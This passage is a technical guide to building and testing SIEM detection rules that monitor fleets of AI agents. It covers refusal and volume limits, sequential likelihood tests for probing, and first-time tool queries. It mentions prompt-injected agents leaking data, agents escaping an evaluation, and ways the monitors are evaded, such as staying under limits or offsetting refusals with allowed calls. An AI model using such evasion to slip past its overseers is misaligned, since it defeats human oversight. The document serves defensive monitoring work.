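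The preview also gives an estimate of the workload. Elastic suggests dividing the number of results by the number of days and comparing the daily average with what the team can handle. If the refusal rule returned 420 alerts over 14 days, the average would be 30 a day.

Sentinel's built-in simulation covers the last 50 runs of a rule, which is a little over four hours for a rule that runs every five minutes. A simulation started at 3 pm would go back only to about 10:50 am and miss the nightly tests, when the 03:12 agent is busy. To include them, the company would have to run the query by hand over a longer period.

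A replay can also overstate how well a rule works live, because last week's late events have all reached the store by then and the query finds refusals that the scheduled rule would have missed. Elastic's manual runs, which apply an enabled rule to a chosen period, create real alerts and can notify people, so Elastic advises silencing the notifications first or testing in a separate workspace.

### Set the severity and write the analyst's steps

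Microsoft bases an alert's severity on the harm the activity could do if the alert is correct. "Low" means there is little immediate impact and an attacker would need several more steps to do damage. "High" means wide-ranging access or an impact that has already occurred. Five refused calls fit "low" because the settings blocked them all.

Vendors do not apply severity scales consistently. Elastic rates its rule for denied model requests "high", but rates *AWS Bedrock Agent or Action Group Manipulation* (2026), a first-time rule for changes to agents already in service, only "medium". The denied requests failed, whereas a successful change could make an agent that staff trust act against them. A team that installs both rules should decide for itself how to rank them.

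An alert needs instructions that someone who did not write the rule can follow. For its Bedrock rule, Elastic tells the analyst to identify the account, then read the new agent's name, model and instructions. The analyst also checks whether the agent can run outside code, especially code in a different Amazon account, and looks for related changes by the same identity over the next hour. If nobody authorised the agent, the analyst deletes it, examines the code it could call and restricts who may create agents.

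Steps for the refusal rule could follow the same pattern:

1. Open the session and find out who or what started it.
2. Compare the refused tools with the task. If the log includes arguments, check the addresses and commands too.
3. Look for a later call that got the same result by another route.
4. Check what else the same credential did in the hour before and after.
5. If the task does not explain the refusals, save the trace, stop the agent and revoke its credential.

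Sentinel normally shows only the alert's basic details and the accounts or machines involved. The company can add the session ID and the refused tools so the analyst doesn't have to search for them.

### Add exceptions, then test again

Elastic's *Tune detection rules* recommends fixing false positives by changing the rule if it would catch normal behaviour at any company. If the rule is sound but fires on something known to be safe at the team's own company, it recommends adding an exception, which suppresses the alert even when the rule's conditions are met.

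Suppose the 03:12 agent tries to fetch the supplier's status page five times whenever the tests fail, and its settings block every attempt. Ignoring all alerts from that agent would be the quickest exception, but it would also hide any attempts to send code to a stranger's website after someone planted an instruction in a failure message. A narrower exception would cover only this agent's blocked fetches to the supplier's address. Claude Code's default log omits the web address needed for that exception, so a company that limits the content it logs may have to use wider exceptions.

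Practical 365 describes a nightly backup that triggered an incident each time it ran. An exclusion for the backup could match on the exact command, the server, the software and its version, and Practical 365 advises using all of these where feasible. If the exclusion specifies the version, though, the alerts return after the next upgrade.

Elastic says customers can exempt automation roles from its agent-manipulation rule if those roles cause false positives. If the deployment system's role is exempt, an intruder who takes over that system could alter every agent in the fleet without triggering the rule. Limiting the exemption to one role, one kind of change and named agents would reduce this risk.

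Trusting an agent's whole program has the same weakness. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data sets. In its analysis of the attack, Elastic argues for rules that fire on outcomes, such as access to credentials or a connection to an unusual destination, even when the activity comes from a trusted agent. Elastic sells such rules, but its argument also fits the case of the Mac where shells running under Claude Code opened a tunnel.

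Sentinel also has a broader, easily overlooked suppression setting, which can stop a rule from running for up to 24 hours after it produces an alert. If one agent triggers the refusal rule at 03:20, the team will get no alerts from that rule about the other 199 agents until the pause ends.

Microsoft allows exceptions either in the query or through an automation rule. An automation rule can close an incident without deleting it, so the team can still review it later. With either method, the company should replay the detection rule with and without the exception and read through everything the exception removes.

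### Plant events to check that the rule still fires

A rule that has raised no alerts for three months may have broken in the first week, or there may have been nothing to detect. Microsoft says Sentinel's health log records delays and failed runs, but a query that uses an outdated field name can still run on time every five minutes and match nothing.

Antivirus teams have long tested their software with a harmless file that it should treat as malware. Elastic's *Add and manage exceptions* suggests using this file, from the European Institute for Computer Anti-Virus Research, to produce a test alert. A company can test its detection rule in a similar way by giving a test agent a forbidden tool that does nothing and having the agent request it five times within a minute. The rule should produce an alert naming that agent within a set time, perhaps 15 minutes.

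The requests have to come from a real agent, because writing five invented rows straight into the SIEM would test the query but skip the agent's software, the collector and the field mapping, where most of the faults described in this section arise. If agents in the fleet use different versions of OpenTelemetry's conventions, the company needs a test agent for each version.

The detection rule should not include an exception for the test agent. An automation rule can check that the test alert arrived and then close the incident. Each test of a first-time rule also needs a new tool name, because the previous name stays in the rule's history for 30 days.

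A weekly test would suit the refusal rule, with extra tests after every software upgrade or new exception. If an alert doesn't arrive, the team can trace the planted calls from the agent to the SIEM and find where they disappeared. A successful test confirms only that five quick refusals from one agent still produce an alert, and the rule would still miss an intruder who stops at four.

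## Counting events in a time window

The company's refusal rule sets a limit of five refused calls in ten minutes. Whether that limit is good depends mainly on how often harmless agents reach it. The company can estimate this before switching the rule on if it knows how much its agents' activity varies.

### The four settings

A rate-based trigger has four settings: the event it counts, the grouping key, the time window and the limit. The table compares the refusal rule with a rule that counts all tool calls. The second rule could reveal an agent stuck in a loop or someone using an agent to copy data in bulk.

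| Setting | Refusal rule | Volume rule |
|---|---|---|
| Event | a tool call that the agent's settings refused | any tool call |
| Grouping key | agent ID | agent ID |
| Window | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Limit | 5 | 60 |

An agent that can delete customer records could delete 59 of them in an hour without triggering the volume rule. For a tool that can do serious damage, the company should base the limit on how much damage it could tolerate and accept the false positives that a low limit brings. Activity that stays under the limit in every window never triggers a rate-based rule, however large the total.

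### What a limit of 60 costs

Each agent in the invented fleet averages 40 tool calls an hour, so the volume rule's limit of 60 is 50% above the average. If calls arrive independently and at a constant average rate, the number in an hour follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly k calls is e⁻⁴⁰ × 40ᵏ / k!. Adding up the chances for 60 calls and above gives a probability of about 0.19% that an agent reaches the limit in a given hour.

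The fleet's 200 agents run for 200 × 24 = 4,800 agent-hours a day. A harmless fleet would therefore produce about 4,800 × 0.0019 ≈ 9 alerts a day, which one analyst could probably handle.

The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its average, or 6.3 calls here, so 60 is more than three standard deviations above 40. If the average stays at 40 but the standard deviation is 20, a count of 60 is only one standard deviation above the average, and an agent reaches it in roughly 15% of hours. The same rule then produces more than 700 false alerts a day.

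| Limit per hour | False alerts a day, Poisson | False alerts a day, standard deviation of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9 | about 730 |
| 70 | one every 19 days | about 390 |
| 80 | less than one in 30 years | about 200 |
| 100 | practically none | about 50 |
| 120 | practically none | about 11 |

The right-hand column assumes a gamma distribution, which cannot go below zero and has a long upper tail. Other distributions with the same standard deviation would give somewhat different figures. To get back to nine alerts a day, the company would have to raise the limit to slightly above 120, and an agent could then triple its activity without triggering an alert.

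Shortening the window makes a count noisier relative to its average, even in the Poisson case. A limit of ten calls in ten minutes is the same rate as 60 an hour, but an agent averages 6.7 calls in ten minutes and reaches ten in about 14% of windows. The fleet has 28,800 of these windows a day, so the company would get nearly 4,000 alerts a day instead of nine. It would need to raise the limit to 18 to get about six.

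But a longer window delays the alert and may mix several tasks. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that runs of ten agent applications lasted from seconds to several hours, and coding tasks often took more than ten minutes, so no single window will fit them all.

### Where the bursts come from

The standard deviation of 20 follows from the fleet's own figures. Each agent runs 100 sessions a day, or about 4.2 an hour, with 9.6 calls in each. If the sessions start independently and all have the same length, calls arrive in blocks of 9.6, and the standard deviation of the hourly count is 9.6 × √4.17 ≈ 19.6. Seven or more sessions in an hour exceed the limit, which happens in about 13% of hours.

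Real sessions differ in length, which makes the bursts bigger. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two weeks of activity on a commercial platform for general-purpose agents. Half of its 948,400 sessions made two model requests or fewer, while the busiest 1% made about 250 or more. The top 5% of sessions accounted for 56.1% of all requests. These are requests to a model rather than tool calls, but a company that based its limit on a typical session would underestimate the busiest ones.

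An agent working without interruption can also reach a limit quickly. In Zheng and colleagues' data, the median time from the start of one model request to the start of the next was 8.3 seconds when the agent was making tool calls on its own. At that pace, an agent that made one tool call per request would make 60 calls in a little over eight minutes.

Ordinary work can produce such runs. An agent may retry a failed call, sometimes with small changes, as Codex did when Sophos' software blocked its attempts to install Python. It may also have to fetch a long list one page at a time. A list of 5,000 customer records takes 50 calls if the tool returns 100 per page.

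An agent can also divide a task among sub-agents, and if they all log under its ID, their calls are counted together under one grouping key. Zheng and colleagues found that only 0.225% of pairs of model requests branching from the same earlier request overlapped in time. Sub-agents raise an hourly count whether they work at the same time or in turn, but they would affect a one-minute count mainly if they worked at the same time, which seems to have been rare on this platform.

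Scheduled jobs will not necessarily cause most of a company's alerts. Zheng and colleagues grouped repeated runs of the same automated work and found that 88.3% of these tasks belonged to groups that typically ran at least every half hour, but the individual tasks were small. The busiest 1% of automatically started tasks made 16 or more model requests, compared with 39 or more for the busiest 1% of tasks that people started. Sessions with only user-started tasks made 80.1% of the requests in the busiest 5% of sessions.

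Agent activity also depends on the time of day. *Vesta* (2026) describes the number of active agent sessions as varying substantially with users' working hours, and on Zheng and colleagues' platform, requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of their daytime level. If an agent that averages 40 calls an hour followed the platform's pattern, with 12 daytime and 12 night-time hours, it would make about 68 calls an hour by day and 12 by night. A limit of 60 calls an hour would then trigger alerts in most daytime hours, but the agent could quadruple its night-time activity without triggering one. Automatically started tasks on the platform were spread more evenly, so an agent like the one that runs at 03:12 may need a different schedule of limits from one that answers employees' questions.

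### A fixed limit, the agent's own past or its peers

A fixed limit such as 60 is easy to explain and test, but it treats a large export job and a small invoice agent alike. The company could instead compare each agent with its own past, or with agents that do similar work. The table shows four invented agents under three limits: a fixed 60, three times the agent's usual count, and three times its group's median for that hour.

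| Agent | Usual calls per hour | Group median this hour | Calls this hour | Fixed limit | Own past | Similar agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large export job | 400 | 380 | 420 | alert | – | – |
| Invoice agent | 4 | 5 | 40 | – | alert | alert |
| Support agent during an outage | 30 | 110 | 120 | alert | alert | – |
| New support agent | unknown | 30 | 100 | alert | no baseline | alert |

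The invoice agent is most worth investigating because it made ten times its usual number of calls, and the fixed limit is the only trigger that does not flag it. The support agent is retrying calls because a shared service is down. All the other agents in its peer group are doing the same, so the group's median rises and the peer comparison produces no alert.

If an outsider planted an instruction in a document that every support agent reads, all of them might misbehave together and still look normal when compared with each other. The company could cover this case by also setting a limit on the group's total event count. An outage would trigger that limit too, but it would produce one alert rather than dozens.

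The company could also set an agent's limit at a percentile of its past hourly counts instead of a multiple of their average, which makes the alert workload easier to predict. At the 99.9th percentile, 0.1% of the fleet's 4,800 daily agent-hours would exceed the limit, giving about five alerts a day whatever the shape of the distribution. This assumes that next month resembles last month. The method also needs plenty of data. Thirty days contain only 720 hours, so the 99.9th percentile is essentially the agent's busiest hour in that period, and one strange hour can raise the limit for a month. Setting a separate limit for each hour of the day leaves only 30 past counts for each.

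Peer groups also need to be chosen carefully, because agents with similar names may do quite different work. Exabeam groups users instead of agents. *Exabeam Agent Behavior Analytics* (Chelmo, 2026) lists detections for an abnormal number of guardrail violations and for a user's first violation within a department or organisation, but gives no error rates.

For the company with the failed tests, fixed limits make most sense for events that should be rare for any agent, such as refusals and deletions. Its volume rule should compare each agent with its own past, or with its peers if the agent is new and doesn't have enough history yet.

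### Microsoft's detections for agents

Microsoft Entra ID Protection, a service that watches for suspicious use of accounts, includes detections of both volume and refusals. It sets a baseline for each agent's normal activity and marks an agent as risky when its behaviour looks suspicious. In Microsoft's documentation as of May 2026, six detections could contribute to this risk:

| Detection | What triggers it |
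|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | the agent targets resources it does not usually access |
| Sign-in spike | the agent signs in more often than usual |
| Failed access attempt | the agent tries and fails to reach a resource it has no permission to use |
| Sign-in by risky user | the agent signs in on behalf of a user whom the service considers risky |
| Confirmed compromised | an administrator confirms that someone has compromised the agent |
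| Microsoft Entra threat intelligence | the activity matches known attack patterns |

The sign-in spike detection compares an agent's sign-ins with its own history. A spike may come from an attacker using automation, as Microsoft suggests, or from an ordinary batch job, since every agent uses automation. The documentation does not specify how large a rise counts as a spike or how much history is used. An agent can also make many tool calls after signing in once, so this detection cannot replace the volume rule.

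Microsoft says a failed access attempt may mean that an attacker is trying a stolen agent token on a resource the agent cannot use. It does not mention a minimum count in its description. The detection covers attempts that reach Entra, so it would miss the refused web request at 03:12, and the company would still need its refusal rule.

All six were "offline" detections, which the service calculates after sign-in. Microsoft says offline detections can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for real-time ones. An agent in the invented fleet makes 1,920 tool calls in 48 hours, so an offline alert may help an investigation but cannot be relied on to interrupt an attack.

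Microsoft's newer and faster Dynamic Agent Risk, announced in October, updates its assessment continuously while an agent works, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026). It combines signals from sources including identity systems, networks and the agent's own activity. The announcement does not establish that the six Entra detections now run in real time.

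### What to count when an agent is probing

An agent testing what it can reach may make only a handful of calls, far below any sensible limit on volume, so refusals are a better clue. Suppose the settings refuse 10% of a normal agent's calls, or about 0.67 every ten minutes. If refusals were independent, a limit of four would produce about 140 false alerts a day across the fleet, five would produce 18 and six would produce two, so a limit of five or six looks reasonable.

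But an agent that repeats one blocked call five times will trigger the rule by itself. If this happened in 1% of the fleet's sessions, it would produce 200 alerts a day. Raising the limit from five to six would hardly help if the agents kept retrying, so what the company counts matters more than the exact limit.

It could count attempts, distinct targets or the share of targets that refuse the agent. A target here is a tool together with the thing the agent tries to reach through it, such as a web address or a database. Three invented agents show how the measures differ:

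| What the agent is doing | Attempts | Distinct targets | Targets that refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying one blocked page | 30 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Checking the links in a manual | 200 | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Looking for a way into other systems | 10 | 10 | 7 | 70% |

A limit of 20 attempts flags two harmless agents, the link checker and the one retrying a single page, but misses the agent that is looking for a way in. A limit of 20 distinct targets flags only the link checker. A rule that requires more than 50% of attempts to be refused flags the agent looking for a way in, but also the one retrying a single page. Requiring at least five distinct targets as well leaves only the agent looking for a way in.

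Evidence for this combination comes from network security. In a port scan, someone tries to connect to many machines to find out which services answer. Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, studied connection logs from two research laboratories. They could not separate known attackers from everyone else by the number of inactive machines an outside computer tried to reach, but the percentage of its targets that were inactive worked much better. The unclassified computers split sharply into those whose connections nearly all succeeded and those whose connections nearly all failed.

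A person scanning a network does not know which machines exist, while an ordinary visitor usually has a working address. This difference may be less clear with agents, because a legitimate coding agent often tries something to see whether it works, and its developer may never have told it what the settings forbid.

### Updating the odds after each call

A rule based on the refused share still needs a way to determine how many targets are enough, because seven refusals out of ten are more convincing than one out of one. Jung and colleagues solved this with a sequential likelihood-ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each new target, the test compares how well two explanations fit the results so far, then raises an alert, clears the source or waits for more evidence.

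Suppose the settings refuse 10% of a normal agent's calls and 60% of a probing agent's calls. A company would have to estimate its own rates. A refusal is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 times as likely from a probing agent as from a normal one, so each refusal makes the odds that the agent is probing 6 times as high. A success is 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44 times as likely, so each success multiplies those odds by 0.44.

The running product of these factors is the likelihood ratio, which starts at 1. An upper threshold determines when to raise an alert:

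threshold = wanted detection rate / acceptable false-alarm rate

If the company wants to detect 99% of probing agents and accepts one false alarm per 100,000 tests of normal agents, the threshold is 0.99 / 0.00001 = 99,000. Successive refusals from different targets would move the ratio as follows:

| Refusals in a row | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 36 |
| 3 | 216 |
| 4 | 1,296 |
| 5 | 7,776 |
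| 6 | 46,656 |
| 7 | 279,936 |

The alert comes on the seventh refusal. If one extra call had succeeded before then, the ratio would be 279,936 × 0.4 / 0.9 = 124,416, still enough for an alert. With two successes, the company would have to wait for an eighth refusal. A probing agent is not usually refused every time, so the test would need about 15 distinct targets on average to raise an alert.

The lower threshold is (1 − 0.99) / (1 − 0.00001), or about 0.01. Six successes in a row bring the ratio below it. At that point, Jung and colleagues' test classified the source as harmless and stopped examining it. An agent that behaves normally on Monday may read a planted instruction on Tuesday, so the company should restart the ratio at 1 and keep examining the agent.

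The false-alarm rate then applies to every restart. If the company ran one test per session, 20,000 tests a day at one false alarm per 100,000 would produce about one false alert every five days. A threshold of 99 would be reached after only three refusals in a row, but would allow a false-alarm rate of about 1%, or up to 200 alerts a day. Many sessions are also too short to include seven different targets if the test restarts with every session, so it may be better to keep the ratio for each agent and reset it only when it reaches a threshold.

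The odds that the agent is probing are the starting odds, which come from the base rate, multiplied by the ratio of 99,000. They are 99,000 to 1 only if the agent was as likely to be probing as not at the start.

Jung and colleagues tested this method on a day of logs from each laboratory and compared it with two intrusion detection programs that used fixed limits. As configured for the comparison, Bro flagged an outside computer after 20 distinct addresses, and Snort flagged one after five within 60 seconds. The results for the larger laboratory were:

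| Method | Precision | Share of scanners detected | Average addresses tried before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential test | 96.3% | 96.0% | 4.1 |
| Bro | 100% | 15.0% | 21.4 |
| Snort | 61.5% | 12.6% | 14.1 |

The sequential test was quicker here than it would be for the invented agents because its threshold was only 99 and the assumed rates of successful connections were far apart, at 80% for a normal visitor and 20% for a scanner.

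These figures probably overstate how well the test works. Nobody knew for certain which computers were scanners, so the researchers labelled many of them by their high share of failed connections, which is also what the test measures. They call their argument "nearly circular", though they also show that these computers resembled known attackers in other respects. The test caught all the scanners that Bro had independently identified, which is better evidence.

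*On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) applies a sequential test to how quickly a computer contacts new destinations, and reports significant advantages over fixed limits.

### How a retry loop breaks the calculation

Multiplying by 6 after every refusal is correct only if the results of different calls are independent once the type of agent is known. For example, a normal agent must have the same 10% chance of refusal on its next call whatever happened on the last one.

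Suppose the 03:12 agent tries to fetch the supplier's status page, but its settings block the request. The agent retries the same address six times and is blocked each time because the settings haven't changed. If the test counts all seven attempts, it calculates a ratio of 279,936 and raises an alert.

The last six refusals add almost no evidence. A normal agent and a probing agent would both have been refused again, so each repeat should leave the ratio at about 6. The test assigns seven refusals from a normal agent a probability of 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. If that agent retries blocked calls, the true probability is 10%, which is the chance that the settings refuse the first call.

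Jung and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only the first attempt to reach each distinct machine. The company can do the same by listing the targets each agent has already tried, for which it needs the tool's arguments. But a list of exact shell commands would count every variation Codex tried as a new target, so the company might group commands by the program they run or the site they contact.

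Refusals from different services may still share a cause. If the agent's credential expires, every service that needs it will refuse the agent, and seven refusals from seven services would again trigger the alert. A quick check is to see whether other agents with the same credential or settings began to fail at the same time. *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Alsaleh and van Oorschot, 2011) reconsidered the method for networks where machines and services come and go. Companies likewise add and withdraw tools, so an agent using last week's list may be refused several times without probing anything.

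The assumed refusal rates can also cause errors in the other direction. With factors of 6 and 0.44, the ratio tends to rise for any agent refused on more than about 31% of new targets. A harmless agent with badly chosen permissions could exceed that rate every day. The company should fix the permissions or estimate the normal rate separately for that kind of agent.

Someone who knows about the test can offset refusals with permitted calls. Three permitted calls to new targets multiply the ratio by about 0.09, which more than cancels one refusal. Jung and colleagues recognised this weakness in port-scan detection, where an attacker could mix connections to known servers into the scan. They suggested giving less weight to successful connections that do not fit what legitimate users normally access.

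At the larger laboratory, 29 of the 33 harmless computers that the test flagged were web crawlers or proxies. A crawler follows links that may be broken, as a research agent does. A proxy forwards requests for many people, so their failures add up under one address, as refusals do under a shared service account.

### When every call succeeds

Refusals are no help if an agent has permission for everything it does. Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of a user who asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls the list_inventory tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. There are no errors and no explicit policy violations.

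Google's Agent Anomaly Detection first flags the session for its number of calls and their repetitive pattern. A language model then examines the conversation and concludes that the user is systematically scraping the catalogue. The resulting alert is rated critical, with a stated probability of 95%. That figure comes from an illustrative example, and the report includes no test showing that 95% of such alerts are correct.

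An employee moving the catalogue to a new system or someone preparing for a stocktake could produce the same sequence of calls. The count shows that the agent retrieved a lot of data in a regular pattern, but the analyst also needs to know who asked for the data, whether that person had permission to take the whole catalogue, and where the data went afterwards.

Google files the alert under resource exhaustion, which Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* defines as covering both intentional and runaway overuse. An agent stuck in a loop may therefore get the same label as a person stealing data, even though the company would want to fix the loop and investigate the theft.

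Page size also affects the count. Retrieving a catalogue of 10,000 items takes 100 calls at 100 items per page, enough to exceed the volume rule's limit if they fall within one hour. At 1,000 items per page, it takes ten calls and the rule does not fire. If the company logs the size of each result, it could count the items returned instead. Both page sizes would then give the same count, but a legitimate export would still exceed the limit.

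Google's recommended responses include restricting bulk access through authorisation checks. This is more useful than lowering the limit when the company can say in advance who may export the catalogue. Those employees could have a separate export tool with its own permission, and a long run of list_inventory calls would then be harder to explain as ordinary work.

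## Flagging a tool an agent has not used before

Someone who copies a product catalogue in large pages makes few calls and gets no refusals, so neither the volume rule nor the refusal rule fires. A first-time rule fires on a single event if that event is new for the agent.

David Alonso wrote a Sentinel rule that flags new tool use by agents on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building and running agents. KQL Search lists the rule's release date as 8 June 2026. The rule runs every hour and looks for tools that an agent has used in the past hour but not in the rest of the past 14 days. Entra's unfamiliar-resource detection applies a similar idea to the resources an agent targets.

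### Alonso's query, line by line

This version has shorter names and leaves out a few columns, but the logic is the same:

```
let calls = AppDependencies
    | where TimeGenerated > ago(14d)
    | extend Agent = tostring(Properties["gen_ai.agent.name"])
    | extend Tool = tolower(tostring(Properties["gen_ai.tool.name"]))
    | where isnotempty(Tool);
let known = calls
    | where TimeGenerated <= ago(1h)
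    | distinct Agent, Tool;
calls
| where TimeGenerated > ago(1h)
| summarize Calls = count(), FirstSeen = min(TimeGenerated) by Agent, Tool
| join kind=leftanti known on Agent, Tool
| extend AccountName = iff(isempty(Agent), "unknown-agent", Agent)
| order by Calls desc
```

The first block collects 14 days of tool calls. It reads the agent and tool names from each record, lowercases the tool name so that "Read" and "read" count as one tool, and drops any record without a tool name. Both names must be on the same record, so the company may first have to copy the agent's name onto its tool spans.

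The second block builds the baseline, a list of every agent and tool pair recorded up to an hour ago. `distinct` keeps one row per pair, so a tool the agent called once counts as much as one it called 10,000 times.

The rest of the query groups the past hour's calls into pairs and uses an anti-join (`leftanti`) to keep only the pairs that are not in the baseline. Suppose the 03:12 agent has used Read and Bash every night for two weeks, and tonight it also uses send_email. The anti-join removes Read and Bash, and the query returns one row for send_email.

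The last two lines label agents that have no name and put the pairs with the most calls at the top. That order helps an analyst investigate a runaway agent, but it would put a single harmful email at the bottom of the list. The full query also returns the model, the project and the tool types, but not the session or the user. A company that adopts it should add the session ID, or the analyst will have to search for the call that caused the alert.

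### Where the query goes wrong

If a supplier renames send_email to send_message, the query flags every agent that uses the tool, even though nothing else has changed. If somebody replaces the code behind send_email and keeps the name, the query returns nothing. Renaming an agent makes all its tools look new, because the query identifies agents by name instead of ID.

A tool that an agent uses every 20 days looks new each time, which causes about 18 false alerts a year. The company cannot fix this by setting a longer look-back in the query's first line, because Microsoft limits a scheduled rule's look-back to 14 days. If the uses come at random and average one every 20 days, the chance of a gap longer than 14 days is e^(−14/20), or about 50%, so half the uses raise an alert. A 30-day baseline would reduce that to 22%, and a 90-day baseline to 1%. To get a longer baseline in Sentinel, the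 company could save the known agent-tool pairs and their last-use dates to a small table each day, then compare new calls with that table.

The anti-join treats all agents with blank names as the same agent, so they share one history. A new agent has no history, so the query flags every tool it uses, a problem called a cold start. An agent with eight tools would produce eight rows, probably on its first day.

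Late telemetry is a bigger problem for this rule than for a counting rule. Suppose an agent calls a new tool at 10:20 but the record reaches the SIEM at 11:30. The 11:00 run misses the call because the record hasn't arrived. By the 12:00 run, the call is more than an hour old, so the query includes it in the baseline. If the agent calls the tool again at 11:40, the 12:00 run matches that call to the baseline and raises no alert. The rule therefore never flags the first call, and it won't flag later ones as long as the agent uses the tool at least once every 14 days.

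For late events, Microsoft suggests selecting by arrival time with the function `ingestion_time()`. This also works here, but both blocks have to change so that calls that arrived within the past hour count as recent and only calls that arrived before then form the baseline. According to Microsoft, Sentinel's near-real-time rules already select by arrival time and run every minute, but each run covers only the preceding minute of arrivals, so the known pairs would probably have to come from a saved table.

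The most serious gap is harmful use of a familiar tool. If an agent runs shell commands every night, the pair of agent and Bash will have been in the baseline for weeks, so using Bash to copy a password file will not trigger a flag. Changing the schedule or the history window will not fix this, because the key does not include what the agent did with the tool.

### One alert, then two weeks of silence

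The query also adds the activity it is supposed to catch to its baseline. Suppose a planted instruction makes the 03:12 agent send its first email, which contains customer data, to a stranger. The 04:00 run flags it. By the 05:00 run, that email is more than an hour old and part of the baseline, so a second email sent at 04:12 raises no alert. If the agent then sends one email a week, each one keeps the pair in the baseline and the rule never flags it again.

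The team therefore gets only one alert. If an analyst dismisses the 04:00 alert as harmless, or nobody reads it, the rule won't flag the harmful behaviour again. If the emails were already going out when the company switched the rule on, it will never flag them.

In a safer design, the company would keep a list of approved pairs and compare new calls with that list instead of the raw history. An unapproved pair would keep raising alerts until an analyst decided whether to approve it, and Sentinel could group the repeats into one incident. The team would have to make a decision on every new pair, but it ought to do that anyway when it closes the alert.

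### Elastic's and Exabeam's versions

Elastic has a rule type for this purpose, so a company does not have to write the anti-join itself. According to Elastic's *New terms rules*, a rule can monitor one field or a combination of two or three. One example rule fires when a user logs in to a host for the first time in 14 days, even if the user and the host are both well known. For agents, the two fields would be the agent's ID and the tool's name.

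The history window is adjustable and can be longer than Sentinel's 14 days. A preview version of Elastic's documentation gives this advice:

| History window | Suits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 days | fast-changing systems with a lot of data | more false positives from values that are merely infrequent |
| 7–30 days | general use | a compromise between the other two |
| 30–90 days | values that are truly rare | slower and needs more computing power |

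It recommends starting with a long window and shortening it once the team knows its data. A short window can be reasonable for an action that nobody should take often. Detection.FYI, which collects detection rules, lists one that fires when an administrator account reads or regenerates a Foundry project's access keys for the first time in seven days. An administrator who does this monthly will trigger it every month, but twelve alerts a year seems tolerable for such a sensitive action.

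Elastic's rules have the same contamination problem as Alonso's query, and it starts sooner. In the documentation's examples, the rule runs every five minutes and looks back six minutes, so a harmful first use becomes part of the history about six minutes after it happens.

Exabeam builds first-time tests into its behavioural analytics product. Chelmo (2026), in *AI Agents Are the New Detection Problem Nobody Designed For*, describes tests of whether an agent or user has ever accessed a given system, used a given tool or moved data in a given way. Chelmo argues that ordinary rules can only approximate "first ever" because they look back over a short period. For example, a rule that looks back less than 20 days would treat a tool used every 20 days as new each time.

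Chelmo also claims that first-time signals are especially valuable while baselines are still forming. This is hard to accept without evidence, because a new agent does nearly everything for the first time in its first week, so a first-time alert contains very little information. Chelmo is Exabeam's director of product marketing and gives no alert counts or error rates. *What's New in New-Scale July 2026* (Chelmo, 2026) describes new first-time detections for installing software packages, creating agents and using an access token to reach an MCP server, but it doesn't give these figures either.

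### The same idea in 1996

Researchers tried this kind of detection on ordinary programs long before AI agents existed. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open or read a file. They mainly studied sendmail, an email delivery program.

For each call, their database listed which calls had followed it one place later, two places later and so on. They checked new runs for combinations missing from the database. In their example, changing one call in a sequence of eight produced four mismatches out of 18 combinations, or 22%.

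To build the database, the researchers sent 112 artificial messages that covered as many normal uses of sendmail as they could think of. New patterns nearly stopped appearing after about 3,000 system calls, and the database ended up with only about 1,500 entries. When they attacked sendmail and a printing program using methods known at the time, between 0.3% and 4.2% of the sequences of six calls were abnormal.

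Two email accounts that forwarded messages to each other in an endless loop, a harmless fault, produced 1.8% abnormal sequences, more than several of the successful intrusions. The experiment also gave no false-positive rate for real use, because the researchers had written the normal messages themselves. In a follow-up, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji collected normal behaviour from live use as well.

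Forrest and colleagues expected the method to work because most programs' code does not change and makes its system calls at fixed places. This reason does not apply to agents, because an agent's model chooses its next step each time, but the method's weaknesses still apply. The method ignored the values passed to each call, as a monitor must if its log omits tool arguments, and the researchers expected it to miss attacks that used only normal calls. They also made no provision for normal behaviour to change over time.

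### How many alerts to expect

Whether a first-time rule is affordable depends on how quickly agents run out of new things to do. Sendmail did so after about 3,000 calls. A company can estimate the figure for its own agents with a formula that I. J. Good published in 1953 and developed with Alan Turing. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) gives it as

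chance that the next call is new ≈ N₁ / N

where N is the number of calls in the record and N₁ is the number of pairs that occur exactly once.

A call picked at random from the N recorded calls would be new compared with the others only if its pair occurs nowhere else. This is true of exactly N₁ calls, so the probability that the next call is new should be about N₁/N.

The invented fleet makes 192,000 calls a day, or 2,688,000 in 14 days. Suppose 400 pairs of agent and tool occur once in that time. The chance that the next call is new is 400 / 2,688,000, or about 0.015%, and over a day that comes to

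192,000 × 400 / 2,688,000 ≈ 29 new pairs.

The 192,000 cancels out, leaving N₁ / 14. A team can therefore estimate its daily workload by counting the pairs that occur once in its history window and dividing by the number of days. The daily figure would vary by about five either way through chance alone. Sentinel's default of one alert per run would reduce the number of alerts, but an analyst would still have 29 pairs to check.

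N₁ / 14 slightly overestimates the number of distinct pairs, because an agent may use a new tool twice in one day. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes a related estimate, Good-Toulmin, that corrects for this. If another 200 pairs occur exactly twice in the 14 days, the next term in the Good-Toulmin estimate subtracts 200 / 14², or about one pair a day. The estimate becomes unreliable for forecasts longer than the record, so two weeks of logs can forecast at most the next two weeks.

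Adding a third field to the key can change the workload enormously. These figures are invented, but a company could make the same table from its own logs with four short queries:

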